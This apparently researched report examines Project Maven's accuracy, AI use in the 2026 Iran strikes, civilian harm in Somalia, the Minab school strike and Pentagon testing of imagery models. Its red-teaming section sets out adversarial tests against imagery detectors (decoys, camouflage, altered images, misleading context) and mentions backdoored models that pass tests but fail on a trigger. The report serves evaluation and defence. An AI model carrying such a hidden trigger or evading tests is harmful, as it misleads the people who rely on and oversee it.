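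After the strike, the operator can watch the effects through the same video feeds, and the Smart System can store the damage assessments. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can also review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. Burnt pipes in the wreckage could still expose the original mistake, but an analyst who is only checking whether the launcher is out of action may see a burnt lorry and record the strike as a success.

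*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. If a yellow box disappears after a strike, the vehicle may be wrecked beyond recognition or have driven away, or the detector may have missed it. Damage assessment software that treated every missing box as a destroyed vehicle would overcount successes, much as NATO did in Kosovo. If the detector still labelled a wreck as a tank, the new list could send aircraft back to bomb it.

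### What the accuracy figures measured

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report. The training data emphasised deserts, and Maven's success rate was lower elsewhere. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) includes an extract about the exercise in which American soldiers first struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

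Other figures have since come out, mostly through Manson's book, but they describe older models.

| Setting | Maven's result | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | Under 50% | Share of detections that were correct |
| First models, new terrain | Under 30%, at times under 10% | "Detection accuracy" |
| Afghanistan | 70% | "Success rate" |
| Philippines | 30% | "Success rate" |
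| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% | Objects identified correctly |

The first row comes from Kraus and the second from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which relays The Intercept's account of the book. The rows do not form a trend because they cover different places and probably different measures. They also all come from one reporter's work, so they do not confirm one another.

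The fall from 70% to 30% is a case of domain shift. People in Afghanistan walked across dusty yellow ground, while those in the Philippines were in front of thick green jungle. Snow caused similar trouble in Ukraine. The American team there gathered new satellite images of Russian tanks and asked its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had got worse when the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because they knew what good performance looked like. A similar decline in the accuracy of damage reports would be harder to notice, because the truth may take weeks to emerge.

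The 60% figure is not enough to calculate how many false alarms Maven produced. If it is a detection rate, the software found 60 of every 100 objects, but it could also have made five false reports or 5,000.

The comparison with people also does not show whether Maven helps, because that depends on how people and the software work together. The table is based on the assumptions that both figures are detection rates and that people and the software miss objects independently of each other.

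| Arrangement | Objects found |
|---|---|
| Analyst examines every image | 84% |
| Maven examines every image | 60% |
| Analyst checks only what Maven flagged | 50% |
| Both examine every image and either find counts | 94% |

Even a mediocre detector finds objects that people miss when it is used alongside analysts, though it also adds false alarms. If it is used as a filter, so that analysts see only what it flags, they miss the 40% of objects it doesn't detect. Filtering can still help when analysts are scarce. If they have time for only a tenth of the images, they will find about 8% of the objects working alone. With Maven as a filter they would find 50%, provided they could check everything it flagged.

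CSIS writes that the Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figure. The old figures are therefore a poor guide to the models in use today, though they are better evidence of how far performance can fall when the scenery changes.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. That averages 342 a day over 38 days, or about one every four minutes. The average doesn't measure how long each target was reviewed, because many people worked at once and staff can prepare fixed targets long before a war.

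CENTCOM listed the 13,000 as "targets struck", while it listed more than 155 Iranian vessels as "damaged or destroyed". As in Kosovo, the number of targets struck does not measure how many the attacks put out of action.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that the campaign used the Smart System to conduct strikes on all 13,000 targets. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that in March CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, credited "advanced AI tools" with reducing work that had taken hours or days to seconds, but did not name a system. He said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. When Breaking Defense asked what the surge in AI use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. It supplied usage figures, including a peak of about 20 billion tokens a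 day, but these do not measure errors.

At the start of the war, the Smart System's language model was Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of its role conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helped other components work together and did not recommend targets directly. Manson says the language models were speeding up the decisions made after targets were found, not finding targets through computer vision.

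These accounts may describe the same work from different positions. If Claude sorted and ranked objects that other software had found, an operator could reasonably say Claude had suggested targets. In that role, a language model would be more likely to drop a qualification from the text than to invent a launcher in a photograph. "Possible launcher" in an analyst's note could become "launcher" in a summary, and the planner would have no reason to check it.

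The language model is also changing. After Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from the products they supply to the department. Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. A replacement would need its own tests, because models can differ widely on the same task, as they did in the place-name experiment.

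### AI in the damage assessments

There is less evidence that AI helped assess damage in Iran than that it helped with targeting. Defense One quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "assess battle damage" at unprecedented speed, and adds that the Smart System's damage assessment component is older than its language models. Klare describes a system that reviews damage reports, not one that judges damage from images. A system that reviews reports would repeat their errors and could add its own.

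Official statements gave less detail. According to Janes, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that battle damage assessment would take time and that CENTCOM would factor the results into its targeting cycle. In the remarks the press quoted, neither Caine nor Cooper attributed any damage assessment to AI.

Small error rates produce many mistakes over a long target list. If the hypothetical rates from the earlier example of 1,000 planned targets applied to 13,000, an automatic list would propose about 2,400 for another attack, nearly 1,200 of which would already be damaged. It would also omit 65 intact targets wrongly classified as damaged. A person could catch many of these mistakes, but only by going back to the images instead of reading the list.

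A separate check on civilian harm has weakened. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut important civilian protection staff, got rid of a database of records and built an AI assistant meant to speed up the work. Reports of civilian deaths are often the first sign that a target was mislabeled, and fewer people are now available to follow up on them.

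### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The table shows the article's counts, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, and the changes calculated from them.

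| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times or more |

Most of the increase comes from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death toll per strike.

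The second part of the increase could be due to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). That is a rise of roughly 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. Death tolls vary even more, because a single strike can kill many people.

Other changes offer a strong alternative explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes, the danger of each one, or both. The Intercept also names these changes, and calls it "nigh impossible"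 to establish AI's role across enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Nation's *Death From Above* quotes a senior Somali security official who said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes. Looser rules would be especially dangerous without enough intelligence, whether or not AI was used.

Maven was also not used steadily throughout the later period. The first special operators to receive it found it useless and disconnected it, Kraus writes. They started using it again only after a contractor came to help, and Manson told Hendrix that it remained "extremely shonky for years". The analysis therefore counts some time when the software was switched off as "after Maven". The project's leaders had chosen Somalia partly because mistakes there would draw less attention, so they introduced Maven where outside scrutiny was already weak.

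The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars collects official statements, local news, social media posts and internal military documents (The Intercept, 2020). New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia and that researchers can attribute another country's strike to the United States. Official figures, meanwhile, may be far too low. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since the campaign began in 2007, while American forces have confirmed five.

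The looser rules could explain the entire rise. Maven may still have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its purposes, but these figures can't separate the two effects or show that Maven saved lives. A useful test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules. The military has the records for this, but they are classified.

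The article's account of a single strike better shows how a detection can cause harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were friends on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and has not released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, Maven still correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake would have been to treat that detection as evidence of who was inside.

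### The case for Maven

The defenders' best argument is that people cannot examine all the imagery. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock with nobody watching the footage. Using a detector that misses 40% of its targets is still better than leaving footage unwatched. During one live raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed.

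Speed can also protect people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites a commander who said that AI had cut the time to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A late warning is useless to a pilot, but there is usually time to check a fixed building again before striking it.

Probasco found that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is strong evidence that the software saves labour, but it does not show that the smaller team made as few mistakes.

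Manson reports in an extract published by Breaking Defense (2026) that supporters also argue algorithms will reduce civilian and friendly-fire deaths. One member of the Maven team told her that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but Patriot's record in 2003 contradicts him. Another blamed the Kabul deaths on the delay in putting AI on drone feeds, but a detector that found the child would not have corrected the belief that the car held a bomb. Stanley argues more carefully that people and machines both make mistakes, that his office tests its algorithms, and that a good team of the two would make fewer mistakes. This is plausible where the person has separate information, such as a second sensor or knowledge of the area, but a person who sees only the yellow box has little to check it against.

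Human approval remains the official rule, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven fired on its own in Iran. What matters in practice is how armed forces use the time they save. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes, 97 for gathering and three for analysis, and software cuts the gathering to seven. In the same 100 minutes, an analyst could now study one target for 93 minutes or process ten targets with three minutes of analysis each. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that forces mainly use such systems to generate as many targets as possible.

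## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Most of the dead were children. The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, and anonymous officials say an American database still listed it as a military target. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and AI's role in the strike is still disputed.

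### From naval base to school

The school and the base stood on the same block. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers near the school were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

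The school had its own website and was active on social media, Air Force Times reports. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers at the base, and others came from local families. The officers' children were civilians too, and their presence did not make the school a lawful target.

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the morning of the attack, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, staff called parents to collect their children. One father drove his son away and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

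Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three. After the first, it says, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents, and the second hit that room. The Associated Press could not verify the number and places the calls before the first explosion. The order matters because a gap long enough to move children might also have given someone time to assess the first hit and cancel the rest. If the missiles were already on their way, even a quick damage assessment would probably have come too late. They were almost certainly Tomahawk cruise missiles, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only country in the fighting known to have them.

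The best-supported death toll comes from Airwars, which identified 157 of the dead by name, according to the Associated Press. The named dead were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. Iranian officials have given figures as high as 175 or more. Some reports give Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total, while others give it as the number of children alone, so part of the disagreement may come from repeated misreporting of that figure.

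### A label that nobody corrected

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains much of the Pentagon's information on foreign military sites, still had the building coded as a military target. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at CENTCOM used the agency's data to create the strike coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

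An analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the official target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. An official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

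The images used for the strike were also reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the fence, entrances and play area had appeared, and should have shown that the building was cut off from the base. The age of the images therefore does not fully explain the mistake. A reviewer may have checked only that the building was still standing, or seen the playground and not recognised it.

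There was at least one more chance to catch the error. The Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). American procedure also includes an optional step, target vetting, to test the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

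The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, during the Kosovo war. The CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The resulting strike killed three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin".

### What the Pentagon has confirmed

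The Pentagon has confirmed very little. An official told NPR anonymously that by early March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation began (Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM. The table separates public statements from the anonymous accounts that provide most of the detail.

| Claim | Who made it |
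|---|---|
| The strike is under investigation | The Pentagon, publicly |
| People make the final decisions on what to shoot | CENTCOM's commander, publicly, about the whole campaign |
| American forces hit the school by mistake | Anonymous officials |
| The target data still listed the building as military | People briefed on the preliminary findings |
| An analyst recognised the school about seven years earlier | An anonymous official; the Los Angeles Times |
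| Senior commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Three anonymous sources |
| New technology probably did not cause the error | Anonymous officials, in March |

President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

The anonymous accounts are consistent with each other, but they are not fully independent, because several sources may have read the same draft findings. Two sources also told Reuters that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used old intelligence (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). The satellite images independently confirm that the school had separated from the base years earlier, but they cannot show what the database contained or who read the warnings.

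Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, a fuller intelligence review that the DIA usually carries out. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

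The sources suggested a political motive. A third-stage assessment in 2025 had found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting the president, and the DIA's director later lost his job. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage because agencies involved in the strike should not run the inquiry.

That is a reasonable argument against letting the DIA judge its own data, but a weaker one for going without a wider review of the intelligence while strikes continued, since other targets could have had equally old entries. According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM also restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although the information might have helped commanders avoid another mistake.

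Members of Congress say the general submitted an initial report in April. CENTCOM then kept it for further review, which the official attributed to years-old failures across several layers of the system. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes how senators tried in June to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right." In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. No public release was known by early December.

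### Was AI to blame?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had examined whether AI models were responsible and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

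The outdated entry is the best-supported explanation of where the error began. The building was no longer part of the base by 2016, a year before Project Maven started, so the entry was probably out of date before any of Maven's software existed. But this does not explain why the building was among more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day, or why nobody had corrected the entry by then.

Albergotti's further claim that AI would be unlikely to make such an error is less convincing. In Vals AI's test, many models marked this school as a target in satellite images taken years after the fence went up. A system that could search the web might have done better, since even Iranian business listings included the school, but one limited to overhead images could easily have made the same mistake.

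Critics of the campaign's speed argue that there were too many targets to check. The first day's total of 1,000 was ten times what American forces could process in a day before Maven, according to a separate article on AI and civilian protection in Just Security. If staff could still properly check only 100 targets a day, the other 900 would have to wait or be struck without a proper check. The most direct evidence for this explanation is the reported decision to bypass warnings, which CNN's sources attributed to a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

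However, the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the school was a fixed building whose entry had been out of date for about ten years. Any shortage of time on the first day was therefore largely their own choice. Maven may have made that choice more tempting by letting commanders strike so many targets at once. But according to CNN, the software displayed a correct warning and people overrode it.

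Staff cuts may also have removed a chance to find the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts under Hegseth had stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. Politico reported that the centre lost about 90% of its staff and that CENTCOM's civilian casualty team shrank from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. But the problem was older than the cuts. Bryant also said the no-strike list was known to be out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note had gone unread since 2019.

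Suspicion of AI rests mainly on how widely the military used it. Klare writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list but calls AI's role unclear. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that the campaign used the Maven Smart System for all its strikes, so the school's entry very likely passed through that software. This leaves several possibilities:

- The software only stored and displayed a target that people had already chosen.
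- It ranked the site highly, which moved it into the first day's strikes.
- A language model summarised the old entry and left out its age.
- A computer vision model examined images of the school and labelled it military.

The public evidence makes the first of these likely but doesn't establish or rule out any of the others. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Both questions could probably be answered from the system's records, which might show when the site entered the list, how it was ranked, which images staff opened and who dismissed the warnings.

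*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that asking only whether an AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because the software is one part of a larger targeting system. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof blames the institution in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). The two positions are compatible. The Pentagon is responsible for its databases, the software it connects to them and deciding how much checking a target needs, so finding that AI contributed would not excuse it.

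### An old label on a new screen

On the known facts, the school was not a hallucinated detection. People had entered the label, which described a real building and had once been correct. Nobody has shown that a model identified the school as a naval building from an image. If records later showed that a vision model had labelled the school as military, that would probably be an ordinary false alarm.

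The case still shows how software can make a wrong identification more persuasive. Just Security's legal analysis suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in the old DIA code without verifying it, the AI may have "laundered" the error into the strike plan and given it a false appearance of analytical confidence. An officer who saw a target marked on a current map might reasonably assume that someone had checked the mark recently.

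The age of an entry matters even if every entry was correct when somebody made it. Suppose that 0.5% of listed military buildings change to civilian use each year. After t years without an update, the share of wrong entries is:

share wrong = 1 − 0.995^t

If 0.5% of correct entries became wrong each year, 5 of 1,000 one-year-old entries would be wrong, compared with about 49 of 1,000 ten-year-old entries. The real rate of change is unknown, but the example shows why the two groups should look different on a screen. A high priority is not evidence that an entry's label is right, because it reflects how important a naval building would be if the label were right.

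The same example suggests why commanders might ignore warnings. If the software attached a warning to every ten-year-old entry, about 95% of the checks would find that the building was still military. Hurried staff could come to treat the warnings as a formality, but skipping all the checks would leave 49 civilian buildings on the list. A warning would be easier to bypass than software that blocked a target from being sent for approval until someone had attached and reviewed a recent image.

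Comparing recent images with one from when the building was still part of the base could have exposed the error. The main changes at the school were visible by 2017, so comparing images from 2025 and 2026 might have shown nothing unusual. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for computer vision to compare images if they notice something odd. It is unknown whether anyone asked for this at Minab.

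The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope software will instead compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. This would help because the check would not depend on the military's own database. It would work less well if a multimodal model received the old label first. Like the place names in the disaster experiment, the words "naval base" might lead the model to describe the sports field as a training ground. Asking the model to describe the building before showing it the label would reduce this risk.

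An analyst who trusted the label when assessing the damage could have recorded the mistaken strike as a success. An official told the Associated Press that the military at first knew only that it had struck nearby, and that it needed time to verify Iran's claim that a school had been hit.

### Calls for reform

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to Just Security's analysis, it is hard to see how decade-old data could meet that standard for a fixed building whose new use was visible in public satellite images. The analysis describes a war crimes prosecution as unlikely, because it would require showing that the attackers intended to hit a civilian building. Dereliction of duty under American military law is a more realistic charge, since prosecutors would only have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should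 have known of it, and neglected it.

The reported bypassing of warnings would strengthen such a case, but it would not by itself prove intent, because a commander could read a warning that an entry is old without learning that the building is a school.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called on the United States to publish its findings, discipline or prosecute those responsible, and make reforms to reduce civilian harm. It also asked Congress to hold a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including the role of AI. It argued that the military should not base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations. That rule would be worth having, but on the known facts it would not have saved the school, because people supplied the label and approved the strike.

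In September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a broader hearing on military AI, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The Minab strike supports that concern even if AI did not select the school, because an officer's approval adds no new evidence when it relies on the same old record that produced the target.

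The Pentagon has mostly answered such criticism by saying that the investigation continues. Admiral Cooper, quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), said that people make the final decisions. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) described Maven as a set of tools that "amplify human judgment" and praised its speed in the Iran campaign. Neither statement addresses how decision-makers would know that a database entry was wrong.

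After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced a programme to use more AI agents. The DIA defended its analysts' work as thorough but did not directly address the delay in replacing MIDB, whose successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified long-standing deficiencies in the system.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. Better software could help the remaining staff find old entries on the target list, but someone would still need the time and authority to remove them.

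## How defence agencies test imagery models

American forces use vision models every day, though nobody has shown that one mislabelled the school in Minab. Two parts of the Pentagon share the job of checking these models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) accredits models that interpret imagery, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) supplies test software and guidance to the rest of the department. Both have described their procedures in public, but most of their results for imagery models are classified or unpublished, so outsiders cannot find out how often the damage detectors the Pentagon uses are wrong.

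### Accreditation at NGA

NGA started its accreditation scheme, AGAIM, as a pilot in August 2024. NGA's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, linked the scheme to positive identification, the requirement to establish what a target is before attacking it. He told reporters that a mistake could mean "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation" (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024).

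NGA (2024) explained at the launch that accreditation examines how soundly a programme develops and tests its models. It does not certify an error rate. A developer could follow good procedures and record its results honestly, yet have a detector that misses half the damage. NGA has also set criteria for model cards, which normally state what a model is for, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. The criteria do not appear to be public. A useful card for a damage detector would list the terrain, sensors and weapons in the test data, so that an analyst could recognise domain shift.

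NGA's chief AI officer oversees the accreditation scheme. NGA gave that post to Mark Munsell, who was already its director of data and digital innovation. NGA manages Maven's computer vision models and also runs the scheme that accredits them. This arrangement is practical because NGA has the imagery experts and classified images that a serious test needs, but it is not independent.

By May 2025, NGA had accredited two models, one that NGA Maven used and one from another intelligence agency (Whitworth, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). A year later, it invited companies to submit models in a 90-day campaign that ran until 21 July 2026 (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026). NGA does not seem to have announced how many passed. That summer, it also asked companies about future analysis tools in a request they could open only on a top-secret network, ExecutiveGov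 reported.

Companies with accredited models could have an advantage in winning contracts, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. That gives them a reason to seek accreditation, but the label could also mislead users. West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often in response to an adviser described as extensively tested, although its advice was no better.

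It's unclear from NGA's public statements when a retrained model needs another review. Whitworth described a field system called GAMBLER that lets a unit train a new model in hours or days instead of months. This could help when snow falls or troops move from desert to jungle, but the new model is not the one that NGA accredited.

The figures NGA publishes mostly concern scale and speed. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told Congress that NGA Maven had more than 30,000 active users, produced millions of detections and had cut the time to find an object by up to 80% in some cases. He gave no error rates. NGA's overview page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, lists improving models "to meet or exceed human detection" among Maven's achievements but gives no figures.

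Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that a detector failed in snow could exploit that. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing how many models failed accreditation or the error rates of models no longer in use.

### Test tools at the Pentagon's AI office

Kitware, a software company, reports in *CDAO JATIC* that Pentagon programmes have tended to build their own test software, with no assurance that one programme's tools would work with another's. CDAO's remedy is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible tools for testing models. The first JATIC call to companies concentrated on image classification and object detection, according to the text in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*. Most damage detectors rely on those two tasks.

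CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes four levels of testing, and a good result on stored images satisfies only the first. For each level, the last column of the table adds a failure that testing could expose in a damage detector.

| Level | What testers examine | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Performance on chosen data | The model calls shadows damage |
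| System | The model working with other software | Building outlines do not line up with the photographs |
| People | Whether it helps users to understand and decide | Analysts approve false reports |
| Operation | Realistic missions against realistic adversaries | Decoys draw a second strike |

Testing is supposed to continue after a system enters service. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) warned that changing data would degrade performance and that adversaries would adapt. CDAO's current web page, *Testing and Evaluation*, asks programmes whether they monitor their systems continuously and whether they have decided what would make them retire one. The questions are for self-assessment, and the page sets no minimum score.

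In *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), the UxSAI programme asked companies for models that recognise objects at sea with precision, detection rate and F1 all above 85%. It promised to test the selected models itself, including their false alarm rates. The request began by stating that computer vision "rarely performs as intended".

Whether a detector meets the precision requirement depends on the mix of test images. The imaginary detector from the first section would meet all three requirements if at least 24% of the test cases showed real damage, but it would fail badly on a sample from the lightly damaged city. A buyer who sets a precision target therefore also has to set the base rate of the test set.

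### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's failures by people acting as adversaries or difficult users. In CDAO's best-documented exercise, the office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tested three large language models, rather than imagery models, on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts took part and reported over 800 potential weaknesses and biases, according to the official release in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered participants a financial bounty. A CDAO spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop (2025) said the medical pilot complemented the office's efforts to speed up the adoption of generative AI.

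The 800 findings average about four per participant. They do not give a failure rate, because CDAO did not publish the number of attempts, and a "potential" weakness may turn out to be harmless. The choice of participants is a more useful precedent than the count, because people who knew the work looked for errors that would matter in it. The equivalent testers for a damage detector would be working imagery analysts. CDAO is not publicly known to have released a comparable count for an imagery model.

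In general terms, a red team for imagery would vary the following conditions.

| Condition | What the team changes | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Adds dummy vehicles or old wrecks | The model reports a working vehicle or a successful strike |
| Camouflage | Covers damage, or paints it on | The grade follows the covering |
| Unfamiliar terrain | Uses snow, jungle or a new style of building | False alarms or misses rise sharply |
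| Altered images | Blurs, compresses or subtly edits the picture | The answer changes when a person would see no relevant difference |
| Misleading context | Keeps the picture and changes the words around it | The answer follows the words |

The last test matters most for multimodal models, which reported more damage in intact scenes when the request named the place. Testers would miss this error if they used only pictures. They should also repeat the test with an old target label and with a report that a strike has just happened, since a military system might give the model both.

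Red teams can miss deliberately planted faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that an adversary could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but fails when it encounters a specific trigger. They cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive red-teaming. Controls on who supplies the training data and who can alter the model would help more than another week of red-teaming.

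### A test plan for a damage detector

A red team chooses difficult cases on purpose, so it can show that a failure happens but not how often. If an agency wants good evidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1%, for example, its testers need a sample that resembles the places where analysts will use the detector.

The testers first fix the model and its damage threshold, so that nobody can adjust either after seeing the results. They then collect intact sites that the developer has never used. If the true false alarm rate were 1%, the chance of a correct result at one intact site would be 99%, and the chance of n correct results in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5%:

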